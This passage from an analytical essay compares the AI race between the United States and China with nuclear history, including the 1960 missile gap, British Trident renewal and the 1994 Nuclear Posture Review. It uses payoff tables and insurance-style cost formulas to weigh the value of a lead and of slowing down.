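Analysts today have a large advantage over the CIA of 1960, which could not find a launch site, because anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. But Anthropic observes that Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models to themselves, and American companies also hold back some of theirs. Public tests therefore compare only the models that companies in each country have chosen to release.

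There is less evidence about China's intentions. Its 2017 plan aimed at world leadership, and its "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and government. Neither goal requires being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that a race to artificial general intelligence was under way, though they saw the rhetoric moving towards one. China could still be sprinting without outsiders knowing, as Groves argued about the German bomb. But an American analyst in 1960 could have cited Khrushchev's boasts as proof of a Soviet sprint, and those boasts were a bluff.

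### The case that the race is real

Anthropic makes the strongest version of this case, which requires only that China has capable laboratories, wants to lead, and would use powerful models for surveillance and war. It does not depend on a Chinese plan to build superintelligence. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and an advance in finding software flaws could be deployed within weeks.

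A lead of a few months can matter in such a field. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

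Anthropic also expects the lead to grow if the United States protects it. More computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and the resulting models help design the next ones. The company thinks a comfortable lead would make safety easier, because companies have less time for testing when a rival is close behind. It dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It sees the competition as permanent and thinks the United States needs to stay ahead throughout.

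### The case that the race is misdescribed

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, agree that there is no finish line but conclude differently. If nobody can win, speed gives only a temporary advantage, and the government should weigh speed against other benefits, as it does with medicines or cars. A lasting victory would require using the advantage to disable China permanently, which would mean a war of conquest that no official has openly proposed.

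Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's advances often help its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and where to look. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire, whereas most AI advances spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

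Anthropic would answer that chips are such a manufacturing lead, and this is the main point of dispute in comparing the two cases. If capability depends mostly on computing power, China's shortage of chips should hold it back for years. If it depends mostly on ideas, the shortage may only lead Chinese laboratories to use their chips more efficiently.

The danger of racing also changes what a country should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The first two number columns below give their payoffs for one country, with higher numbers better. They object that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, through accidents, loss of control or a preventive war. The last two columns illustrate what happens when this danger halves the payoffs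 of racing.

| The country's choice | Racing is safe, rival holds back | Racing is safe, rival races | Racing is dangerous, rival holds back | Racing is dangerous, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When racing is safe, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it need not know what the rival intends. When racing is dangerous, the country should race only if its rival will. Let *p* be the probability that the rival races. Racing is then worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, and holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), so racing is worth more only when *p* is above one half. A country that estimates *p* at 0.8 when it is really 0.3 will race by mistake, and this will probably make the rival think the country is more likely to race.

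Liu and Widder describe this loop in the AI industry, where claims about a race justify spending and new restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of a race. Both sides can sincerely believe in the race, as the Air Force believed in the missile gap in 1960. It is therefore hard to separate the two cases by listening to officials, and measurements would help more.

| Measurement | Result that would support the race | Result that would count against it |
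|---|---|---|
| Time between an American advance and a Chinese match, over several years | It lengthens as the gap in computing power widens | It stays at a few months however fast the leader moves |
| What Chinese laboratories can do without copying American models | They keep pace by themselves | They fall well behind once companies block the copying |
| How China uses its scarce advanced chips | It concentrates them on a few very large training runs | It spreads them across industry and public services |
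| What a lead of a few months is worth | Defenders gain protection that a later start would not have given them | Rivals catch up before the lead has changed anything |
| Whether China's pace follows America's | It stays the same when American companies slow down | It falls when they slow down |

Outside testers could produce the first of these figures now, at least for released models, by running every new Chinese model on the tests that earlier American models passed. Satellite images and trade records would help with the figure for chips, as photographs of launch sites helped with the count of Soviet missiles in 1961. Nobody can learn whether China would slow down unless one side tries slowing down or at least negotiates. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, have begun to discuss AI, and they were due to continue in Shenzhen in November 2026.

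## Insurance against an uncertain future: British Trident and the AI lead

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the British government had to justify its nuclear weapons without the enemy it had bought them to deter. Ministers called the weapons insurance against threats they could not rule out. This argument is harder to test than a claim about an existing threat. Photographs of launch sites could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but they cannot show that a country will be free of nuclear threats for the next fifty years.

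Keeping a capability as insurance can be sound, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But the condition that supports this reason is much less likely to stop being true than a claim about a current threat. The Soviet threat ended, but it remains true that a threat might return for as long as anyone can imagine one. The United States reasoned in a similar way when it adopted its nuclear "hedge" in 1994, and so do people who say that a country must stay ahead in AI because others might catch up.

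### From the Soviet threat to an unknown one

Britain's nuclear force consists of four submarines that carry American Trident missiles with British warheads, and one submarine is always on patrol. Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident in July 1980 to replace the older Polaris missile. The defence secretary, Francis Pym (1980), told the House of Commons that such a force was essential to British and Western security.

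The Ministry of Defence gave its reasons for buying Trident in *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (1980). The Soviet Union had grown stronger since Britain's earlier nuclear decisions and had just invaded Afghanistan. A future Soviet leadership might also doubt that America would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe, and an independent British force would make it more dangerous to act on that doubt.

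The officials already called the force insurance, but they meant insurance against a specific risk that Soviet leaders would misjudge American resolve. They also wanted the force to last at least 25 years, well into the 2010s, and nobody could forecast Soviet behaviour that far ahead. Trident entered service in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Tony Blair's government then had to decide whether to replace the submarines. In its policy statement *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent* (2006), the government admitted that no state had both the intent to threaten Britain's vital interests and the nuclear weapons to do so, but added that this was "not a reliable guide to the future". It warned that between 2020 and 2050 a major nuclear threat might re-emerge, new nuclear states might appear, or a government might help terrorists to get a bomb. According to Ritchie,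 in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, Blair told MPs that those who predicted no nuclear confrontation with a major power were probably right, but that nobody could be certain.

The government expected to spend £15–20 billion on the new submarines and related work, and then 5–6 per cent of the defence budget each year to run the force. On 14 March 2007 the Commons approved the plan by 409 votes to 161, with 88 Labour MPs voting against their own government, according to the British Academy's *Upgrade*. Ministers had partly replaced the justification, keeping the word "insurance" but dropping the Soviet risk it had covered.

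### When insurance is worth its cost

A government can compare what it pays each year to keep a capability with the loss it expects to avoid. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the capability, and A the expected yearly cost of accidents with it, including a war that starts by mistake. Let p be the chance in any year that the need for the capability returns. A country that has given the capability up may still have time to rebuild it, so let S be the share of cases in which it would not, because rebuild time exceeds warning time. L is the loss that the capability would prevent in those cases. Keeping it is worthwhile if

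C + A < p × S × L

As an invented example, if C is 5, A is 1 and L is 1,000 in the same units, and p is 1 per cent, then the left side is 6 and the right side is 0.01 × S × 1,000, or 10 × S. The country should keep the capability if S is above 0.6, meaning that it would run out of time in more than six cases out of ten.

With these figures, a change in circumstances can end the justification. If relations with the rival improve and p falls to 0.5 per cent, the right side can never exceed 5, so the country should give up the capability even if it could never rebuild it in time. Faster rebuilding could also end the justification by lowering S below 0.6, even if the threat stays the same.

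The British government's best argument in 2006 was about S. Some critics had proposed keeping only a dormant capability and rebuilding the force if a threat appeared. Ministers replied that rebuilding would probably take longer than any warning they would get. Trident had taken 14 years from purchase to deployment, even with a good deal of design work already done. Ministers expected the next submarines to take about 17 years, because safety standards had risen and British industry had less capacity than in 1980. Another government can become hostile much faster than that, so S is close to 1.

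### A loss without limit

The problem is L, because a large enough value justifies keeping the capability whenever p and S are greater than zero. If p is one in a million and S is 0.1, any L above 60 million is enough. Anyone who puts no limit on the value of national survival makes L infinite, so the right side of the formula is always larger. An arms treaty, a friendly government in Moscow or a faster way to rebuild could then never end the justification, because none of them can reduce p or S to exactly zero.

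The Trident Commission, a cross-party group, came close to this position in July 2014. Its chairs included a former Conservative foreign secretary and the Labour defence secretary who had defended the 2006 decision. It recommended that Britain keep nuclear weapons, according to *Trident Commission*, a summary by BASIC, the research organisation that published the findings. The commissioners' test, quoted in the BBC's *Keeping Trident nuclear weapons 'in UK's national interest'*, was whether there was "more than a negligible chance" that the weapons might play a decisive role. They were more specific than ministers had been, since they relied on only three scenarios, according to The Conversation's *Trident report just the start of the debate on UK nuclear future*. Even so, almost any threat that a planner can describe in detail has more than a negligible chance of happening.

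If L has no limit, A has none either, because nuclear weapons can cause a catastrophe through a false alarm or a crisis that gets out of hand. The formula cannot be used to choose between two unlimited losses. The economist Carl Lundgren estimated that the risk of nuclear war averaged 2.1 per cent a year over the first 66 years of the nuclear age. Ritchie (2016), in *Sustaining Trident*, cites this figure to dispute the word "insurance". Lundgren worked from near misses, since there has been no nuclear war to count, and American and Soviet forces presumably account for most of the risk. Britain's share is much smaller, but it is above zero.

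In practice ministers do not treat every nuclear loss as unlimited. Britain buys its missiles from the United States and could lose that supply if relations broke down for good. In 2006 the UK government judged this highly unlikely and decided that an all-British system would cost more than it was worth. Ministers may have been right both to keep Trident and to accept this risk, but when they wanted to, they could evidently weigh a small chance of a very bad outcome against the expense of insuring against it.

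### Ritchie's charge of dogma

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, raised the charge of dogma in the title of a 2009 article. He has since called the official position "nuclear absolutism", meaning the belief that deterrence works, that Britain needs the weapons, and that even considering giving them up is irresponsible.

Nobody can predict the future, but Ritchie (2008), in *What is Trident For?*, objected that ministers retreated to this truism whenever anyone asked what the weapons were for. The future may bring pandemics, failed states and water shortages, and nuclear weapons help with none of them. Britain has also promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear countries that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to consider using them only in extreme cases of self-defence. In the formula, p should therefore be the chance of a narrow kind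 of threat, not the chance of any disaster.

Ritchie tried to identify those threats. He listed 53 countries that had nuclear weapons, might build them or had the technical means to, then removed Britain's allies and most of the states it had good relations with. That left eight: Russia, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria. An analyst can estimate p for each country on such a list and revise it as relations change, but nobody can do this for "uncertainty" in general.

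He also dislikes the word "insurance" because an insurer pays after a loss, whereas nuclear weapons can only make an attack less likely and may fail to do so. If the weapons would prevent the loss in one case out of three, L in the invented example drops from 1,000 to about 333. The right side is then at most 3.3, which is less than the cost of 6, so the country should give the weapons up.

Nobody knows whether the true share is one in three or nine in ten. Beaumont found that the only proof the Thatcher and Blair governments could offer was that no attack had come. This gives ministers unusual freedom to describe what the weapons achieve, but it also means they must constantly justify them without observable evidence to settle the matter. Nicholas Witney, an official at the Ministry of Defence, wrote in 1994 that the government needed to "refurbish the rationale" now that the Soviet Union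 had gone. Beaumont did not try to establish whether the weapons deter, so his findings are a reason to doubt any figure for L but not to set it at zero.

Keeping the weapons may also change p. Any government could give the "just in case" reason, and if enough of them did, Britain would face more nuclear states. David Broucher, a former British disarmament ambassador, warned in 2006 that the weapons would look like "an insurance policy against all comers". The government replied that nobody would follow Britain if it disarmed, and that Iran and North Korea had signed a treaty not to build such weapons. It was probably right that nobody would follow, but Broucher was worried about the example Britain set by renewing.

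### What Russia did in 2014 and 2022

In September 2013 Ritchie told the Commons defence committee that relations with Russia and China had improved overall since the Cold War. He thought it "barely conceivable" that British nuclear threats would help to resolve a confrontation with either. He quoted Michael Quinlan, who had once been the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence and supported keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Quinlan had written in 2006 that it was hard to imagine Russia becoming a military threat to the European Union's members again. Six months after Ritchie testified, Russia annexed Crimea, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

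People who had wanted to keep the weapons could fairly say they had been right about the future. Ministers had written in 2006 that a state's intentions could change quickly and that a good trend was no guarantee. They could not say when a threat would come or from whom, but a careful critic and an experienced insider had both misjudged Russia.

They can make an even stronger argument from the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose MPs had voted against new submarines in March 2007 and reversed the decision when Russia took Crimea seven years later. On the government's estimate of 17 years, the first new submarine would have gone on patrol in 2031. The government expected that it could not guarantee continuous patrols with the old submarines after about 2024, so Britain would have had a gap in its protection of about seven years, beginning two years after the invasion of Ukraine. The gap might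 have been shorter, because the navy has kept the old submarines going for longer than planned. But the first replacement is not due until the early 2030s, about 25 years after the vote, partly because ministers chose to delay it. The eight years between the annexation of Crimea and the invasion would have been too short to build a force from nothing.

A late start would also have been dangerous. If a government begins building nuclear weapons during a crisis, its opponent may see this as preparation for war and feel pressed to act before the weapons are ready. A force that already exists does not create this pressure.

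Defenders add that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, as officials wrote in 1980. This is true, and it means that p will never reach zero. By itself, though, it has little bearing on rebuild time, because a country that gives up its weapons keeps the knowledge of how to make them. Britain would lose shipyards, design teams and trained crews, which is why the 17-year estimate is the better argument.

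The government changed its plans as the danger grew. In 2010 it decided to lower the ceiling on its warhead stockpile from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260, according to Janes' *UK Integrated Review seeks to strengthen deterrence*. That was a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ministers cited a changing security environment in general terms. The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) was more specific, naming war in Europe, growing Russian aggression and new nuclear risks. In the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, the defence secretary promised £15 billion for a new warhead before the next election. *UK SDR 2025* (Jennings, 2025) reports that the review also proposed giving the Royal Air Force back the nuclear role it had lost in the late 1990s. Later the same month, the government announced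 that it would buy suitable aircraft.

For the first time since the Cold War, then, British ministers could justify Trident by pointing to an actual threat. But they did not make keeping the weapons depend on what Russia did. In *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), a public guide, the Ministry of Defence promised that a "triple-lock" would safeguard the country for generations. The three commitments are to build four new submarines, always keep one at sea and pay for all future upgrades.

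### What would have counted against keeping Trident

If Russia had stayed friendly until 2026, defenders of Trident could have said that the threat might still come or that the weapons had prevented it. Critics object that events cannot support a view that no event could contradict. The objection is partly right, and some hypothetical figures show how much of it holds.

Suppose that in 2006 a defender of Trident put the chance of Russia turning hostile at 2 per cent a year and a critic put it at 0.1 per cent. Over eight years, those estimates imply chances of 15 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 therefore favoured the defender's estimate by a factor of about 19. Eight quiet years would have favoured the critic's estimate by a factor of only 1.2, and it would take about 150 quiet years to provide evidence as strong as Crimea did.

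Defenders are therefore entitled to give a few peaceful decades little weight, but not zero, since peace is weak evidence about a rare danger. A minister who says only that a threat "cannot be ruled out" has given no probability that a quiet year could reduce or a hostile one confirm. Events in 2014 vindicated people who had thought Russian aggression reasonably likely, but gave much less support to those who had merely called it possible, since almost nobody had disagreed with that.

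The government said in 2006 what would have to change before Britain could disarm completely. Other states would need to make much greater progress in reducing their stockpiles, and countries would have to keep their promises not to spread nuclear weapons, both of which can be observed. Since then North Korea has built a nuclear arsenal and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces has expired, so the government was entitled, by its own test, to keep the weapons. Elsewhere in the same document, however, ministers asked for "compelling evidence" that a nuclear threat to Britain would not re-emerge. No one could ever supply such evidence about the next fifty years, so this second test would rule out disarmament even if the first were met.

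Russia's conduct is good evidence about p and S but weak evidence about L. Russia invaded Ukraine, which was not in NATO, but has invaded no NATO member, with or without nuclear weapons. Britain has so far been no safer from invasion than Poland, which has no nuclear weapons. American weapons could explain this, as could NATO's conventional forces or a lack of Russian interest in invading. Witney pointed out in 1995 that a good case for nuclear deterrence is not necessarily a good case for specifically British weapons. The government still gives its 1980 answer, that an enemy might doubt America's commitment. If so, the value of the British force depends on how reliable America is, and ministers could report on that openly at each renewal.

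Ritchie did not change his conclusion after Russia annexed Crimea. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, argued in 2015 that Russia had lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons and that Britain should respond mainly by modernising its own. Ritchie replied that responding in kind would lock Europe into a nuclear confrontation, and that talks and help for Ukraine's economy mattered more. He thought Moscow saw its policy as primarily defensive. That view looks much weaker since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the case for doubting what British weapons add is no weaker.

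### Staying ahead in case others catch up

The argument that America must lead in AI often has the same form, and Trump's version does not depend on any estimate of China's progress. To use the formula, supporters would have to define its terms more exactly. C becomes the yearly cost of staying ahead instead of keeping level, and A includes any extra accidents caused by moving fast. The term p is the chance that a rival gains a dangerous advantage in a given year if the leader eases off. S is the share of those cases in which the leader could not recover in time, and L is the loss that staying ahead would have prevented.

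Rebuild time depends on what the country gives up. The times below are rough judgements, except for DeepSeek's.

| What the country stops doing | What it must do to recover | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model, which it keeps in storage | Load the model onto computers again | Hours or days |
| Training at the frontier, while keeping its staff and data centres | Resume research and training | Months (DeepSeek took four to match OpenAI's o1) |
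| Supporting the industry, so that staff leave and data centres go to other uses | Hire, build and buy chips again | Years |

A country that only pauses training is therefore in a far better position than Britain would have been without submarines. Nobody can uninvent AI, so the methods and the people who know them remain, which also shortens the time needed to rebuild.

However, rivals keep improving their models while the country waits, so it has to match what they have by then. The country may also get very little warning, since a laboratory can train a powerful model without releasing it. If catching up takes four months and a rival uses its new model to attack computer systems after four weeks, S is close to 1. For slower dangers, such as a rival's army gradually adopting better software, the country would have time to respond and S would be low. The insurance argument is much stronger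 for cyberattacks than for economic rivalry, though better defences at home would also reduce the loss from a cyberattack without requiring a lead.

In another invented example, staying ahead costs 20 a year and adds 30 in expected accident losses, p is 20 per cent and L is again 1,000. The left side is 50 and the right side is 200 × S, so the country should stay ahead if S is above 0.25. If expected accident losses are 100 instead, S has to be above 0.6. If they are 180, the left side reaches 200, and staying ahead is not worthwhile whatever S is.

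The case for Trident needs an enormous L, but the case for the AI lead does not, because a rival is fairly likely to catch up. The answer for AI depends much more on A, which is hard to estimate while researchers understand so little of what happens inside their models. People who treat defeat by China as an unlimited loss face the same difficulty as the defenders of Trident, since losing control of a very powerful system could also be an unlimited loss.

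The best case for never easing off is that AI can be used in AI research. If a rival's models start to speed up its research, the gap may widen every month, and a country that had fallen behind might never recover. S would then be close to 1 for every kind of danger. But faster research also leaves less time to find faults in each model before it helps build the next, so A rises too. That is why the same acceleration led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

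### How long a lead lets a country slow down

Amodei proposes that a country give up some of its lead to be more cautious. How much it can give up depends on how much it wants to keep and on whether its rival slows down too.

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and wants to keep a reserve of at least three months, to cover the time needed to restart training and the chance that it has overestimated its lead. In the table, "normal" is the pace at which both countries were moving before. The final column gives the extra time the leader gets for safety work, compared with making the same progress at the normal pace.

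| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Months until the lead falls to three | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Half of normal | Normal | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters of normal | Normal | 24 | 6 |
| Stopped | 60 per cent of normal | 10 | 10 |
| Half of normal | 60 per cent of normal | 60 | 30 |

If the rival keeps its normal pace, the leader gains six months, which is its lead minus the reserve, whether it slows sharply or gently. The leader gains more if the rival slows too, which could happen by agreement or because the rival has been copying the leader and now has less to copy. With the leader at half pace and the rival at 60 per cent, the extra time rises to two and a half years.

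If China keeps its current pace, a lead of several months is too short to provide the one or two extra years that Amodei hopes for. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the United States to secure would provide 9 to 21 extra months after subtracting the same three-month reserve. The country would gain nothing by training faster to lengthen its lead, since it would be rushing so that it could slow down later. That is one reason to prefer restrictions on chip sales, which lengthen the lead by slowing China. But the restrictions may also make the Chinese government less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, and in the table such an agreement is worth more than several extra months of lead.

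Whether a country can use any of its lead for caution depends on how much it holds in reserve. A government that is unsure of its estimate should hold more than three months, because if its nine-month lead is really five months, a three-month reserve leaves only two for caution. But it has to choose some figure. Officials who say the country must stay as far ahead as possible are treating the whole lead as a reserve, which leaves no room to slow down whether the lead is two months or two years.

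## Budgets, careers and secrecy: land-based missiles and the AI industry

The people who judge how large a reserve to hold, whether of warheads or of months of lead in AI, usually work for the organisations that run the capability. They know it best, and their budgets and careers depend on it. Dick Cheney saw an extreme case around 1990 when, as US defense secretary, he asked how the military chose the roughly 12,500 targets in its nuclear war plan and learned that his own aides did not know. A general spent 18 months investigating. According to an account quoted in Nolan (2000), *Preparing for the 2001 Nuclear Posture Review*, Cheney concluded that whenever the Pentagon bought a new nuclear weapon, the planners had found targets for the extra warheads. They had aimed nearly 40 weapons at Kiev alone.

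The Heritage Foundation's *What the Pentagon's Nuclear Doctrine Review Should Say* stated a common conservative view of the 1990s, that the United States should have enough strategic weapons to destroy its list of military targets. That rule is workable only if planners choose the targets first, because planners who pick targets to use up the weapons can justify any number of them.

### Putting more money into a failing choice

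One explanation for this kind of behaviour is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing choice because one made it oneself. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested it on 240 business students. Each played an executive at a struggling company that had $10 million to give to one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that somebody else had chosen it. Half then learned that the chosen division had done badly over the next five years, and half that it had done well. Each student could then divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

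Among students who had made the first choice, those who received bad news put 64.8 per cent of the new money, about $13 million, back into the same division. Those who received good news put back 46.0 per cent, about $9 million. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice.

Researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 people. On average, participants reinvested 54.1 per cent after bad news and about 55 per cent after good news. Michał Białek and colleagues (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave Staw's own text to another 365 people, who put more money into whichever division looked more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments,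 lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan fixed in advance, found partial support. Management researchers who pooled about 35 years of work still regard the broader tendency to escalate commitment as robust, but they find many causes for it besides personal responsibility. Staw's result is therefore weak evidence about how governments behave.

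Even when people escalate, they may not be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students had too little information to tell which division deserved the money, so either choice was defensible. They also note that persisting can make sense for a manager even when it is bad for the firm, because giving up puts a mistake on the record.

Staw's explanation does not fit the Kiev targets well either. The captains and majors who wrote the war plan moved on after a few years, so most of them had no old decision of their own to defend. Their job was to assign the available warheads to targets.

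### The search for a post-Soviet rationale

In October 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, announced a Nuclear Posture Review, the first full study of American nuclear forces since the Cold War. Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, ran it with Major General John Admire of the military's Joint Staff. Six groups of officers and civilians each took a topic, from the role of nuclear weapons to their safety. The civilians wanted to reopen basic questions, including whether the United States still needed the triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, why it should aim at Russian missiles when the danger of a Soviet surprise attack had disappeared, and why it should keep any weapons on alert.

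Strategic Command, the headquarters that would carry out a nuclear war, distrusted Carter from the start. According to *The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review* (2005), its staff collected background information on him and expected "an uphill battle" to persuade officials like him that nuclear weapons had a wider role.

The reformers lost their sponsor when Aspin resigned in January 1994. The same month, Admire wrote to Carter that the armed services were worried about how he would approve the groups' findings. Carter responded by speeding up the timetable. A retired admiral, Bobby Inman, complained to Admiral Henry Chiles, the head of Strategic Command, that Carter would fill the gap with "grab-bag thinking" and then ask the defense secretary to approve it.

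Carter then proposed a much smaller force, with no land-based missiles, no nuclear weapons on bombers and 1,550 warheads on ten submarines. The four services jointly protested that he was promoting his own idea over the recommendations of the group studying the question. Senator Strom Thurmond demanded to know why Chiles was letting Carter discuss giving up the triad. On 20 April Chiles told a Senate committee that he did not want to pre-empt the review, and then said that the triad "remains appropriate".

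The working groups broke down in early summer. Chiles asked his own advisers to describe the right force, and in July they gave him a six-page paper, *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*. He sent it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who praised its treatment of hedging against future uncertainty. Clinton approved the final recommendations on 18 September. The Pentagon published them as a press release and a set of slides, and did not issue a full report.

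| | Carter's proposal | What Clinton approved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | None | About 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each |
| Missile submarines | 10 | 14 |
| Nuclear bombers | None | 66 B-52s and 20 B-2s |
| Deployed long-range warheads | 1,550 | 3,000–3,500, as already planned |

Clinton accepted fewer submarines and bombers than the Pentagon had planned, and gave up the ability to put nuclear weapons on surface ships. But he kept the triad, the bombs in Europe and the option of using nuclear weapons first.

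Nolan blames the president's absence and the decision to leave the work to mid-level Pentagon officials, who were never likely to recommend much change. Sauer (2005), in *Nuclear inertia*, based on interviews with dozens of those involved, adds dogmatic thinking and suggests that civilians had lost control of the military. Jack Mendelsohn, a former arms control official, criticized the book in the Arms Control Association's *The Muddle of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Strategy* for relying too much on secondary sources, and thought Sauer should have focused on the failure of Clinton and his National Security Council to make the case for change.

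Cheney's experience supports Nolan and Mendelsohn's argument. He faced the same organisations and cut thousands of targets without public opposition, because everyone knew the president backed him. But his task was easier than Carter's. Removing targets from a list does not close air bases, whereas Carter wanted to end the nuclear mission of the Air Force's missile and bomber crews.

### "Lead but hedge"

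The Pentagon summed up the outcome as "lead but hedge". The United States would lead other countries by shrinking its arsenal, and hedge by keeping a reserve of warheads that crews could put back on missiles and bombers in a crisis. START II, which the United States and Russia had signed but not ratified, would limit each side to 3,500 deployed warheads. With the reserve, the United States could return to the START I level of about 6,000.

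The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995) openly acknowledges that the Warsaw Pact threat had gone and that officials could identify no equivalent. They instead justified the remaining force by arguing that Russia had the only arsenal able to threaten the survival of American nuclear forces, and that a change of government in Moscow could bring back the danger "literally overnight".

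The officials' caution was reasonable. Russia still had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, and the removal of Soviet weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus was incomplete. The United States was not developing new nuclear weapons, so it would have needed years to rebuild a force it had dismantled. Russia's later wars have made the officials look wiser than their critics thought at the time.

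The hedge also gave them a sound argument against Carter's force. In *Toward a New Nuclear Posture*, former senator Robert Kerrey and the analyst William Hartung put the capacity of a Trident submarine at 192 warheads. Fourteen submarines could therefore carry 2,688. The Pentagon planned to load about 1,750, which left room for more than 900 in an emergency. Carter's ten submarines could carry 1,920, only 370 more than he proposed to load. Raising each of 500 Minuteman missiles from one warhead to three would add another 1,000.

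People who thought the United States might have to match a Russian build-up had an honest reason to prefer the larger force, but the extra room was worth little to anyone who thought 1,550 warheads on submarines would deter Russia however many it built. The choice depended on what the weapons were for. One of the six groups had that question as its topic, but about two years later the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Pentagon had compared forces without considering the purpose of nuclear weapons in the new era.

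Carter later defended the outcome in public. In March 1997 he and John Deutch, who had been deputy defense secretary during the review, wrote in *No Nukes?*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that Clinton had rightly approved all the recommendations, including waiting for Russia to ratify START II before cutting further. They also wrote that the two arsenals had not adapted fast enough and that the war plan's calculations should no longer determine the size of the American force. For the next stage they proposed 1,500 to 2,500 warheads of all kinds on each side.

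Congress then made the hedge harder to undo by barring cuts below START I levels until Russia ratified START II. Russia ratified the treaty in the spring of 2000, but that October Congress kept the bar. Defenders of the bar could say that the Russian parliament had attached conditions, and START II never took effect, but Congress had made ratification the event that would lift the restriction.

President George W. Bush's 2001 review kept the 1994 force structure. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the number Ashton Carter had proposed in 1994. The United States spread its warheads across all three parts of the triad.

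President Biden met similar resistance when he wanted to declare that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter or answer a nuclear attack. Mount (2022), in *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*, describes how the options narrowed. In January 2021 the head of Strategic Command said the purpose of a review should be "validation, that we like the strategy we have". Republican senators and civil servants attacked the views of Leonor Tomero, the official managing the review, and she lost her post in what the Pentagon called a reorganisation. Mount also blames Biden for never ordering officials to develop the option he preferred. By the time the administration published its review in October 2022, without the declaration, Russia had invaded Ukraine and allies were more nervous about any change. Officials had resisted the policy before the invasion, but the invasion gave them a better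 argument.

### Land-based missiles and Sentinel

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos on the northern Great Plains. The Air Force first fielded them in 1970 and plans to replace them with the Sentinel, which Northrop Grumman is developing under a contract that no other company bid for. In the 1960s officials justified the Minuteman as a way to close the missile gap, and later as a way to stay ahead. Officials still give the reasons used in the 1990s, but they now put less emphasis on how quickly the missiles can strike and more on how many warheads an attacker would have to use against the silos.

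| Reason for land-based missiles | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| They can respond promptly | The president may need to strike within minutes, and submarines could not do it well enough | The Pentagon said in 1995 that submarine missiles could threaten almost the entire range of strategic targets |
| They raise the cost of a first strike | An attacker must use many warheads on the silos and has few to spare | The attacker may build more warheads |
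| They insure against the failure of submarines or bombers | A technical fault or a new way of finding submarines could disable the rest of the force | Bombers also provide this insurance, though more slowly |

One argument for land-based missiles is that destroying them in their silos would use up much of an attacker's arsenal. This argument grew stronger as arsenals shrank. In 1994 an attacker aiming two warheads at each of 500 silos would have needed 1,000, or 29 per cent of the 3,500 that START II would have allowed Russia. The United States now has about 450 silos, some of them empty, and an attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying the missiles would need 900 warheads. That is 58 per cent of the 1,550 that Russia could deploy until the last treaty expired in February 2026. If Russia doubled its deployed warheads, the share would fall back to 29 per cent. Officials tend to cite a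 rival's build-up as a reason for new land-based missiles, but by this argument a build-up makes the missiles less useful.

The same argument applies to the existing missiles, because an attacker has to destroy any silo that might hold a working Minuteman. The case for Sentinel therefore depends on how long the old missiles will last. The Government Accountability Office reported in September 2025 that the Air Force considered it feasible to operate Minuteman III until 2050, though with growing risks from ageing parts.

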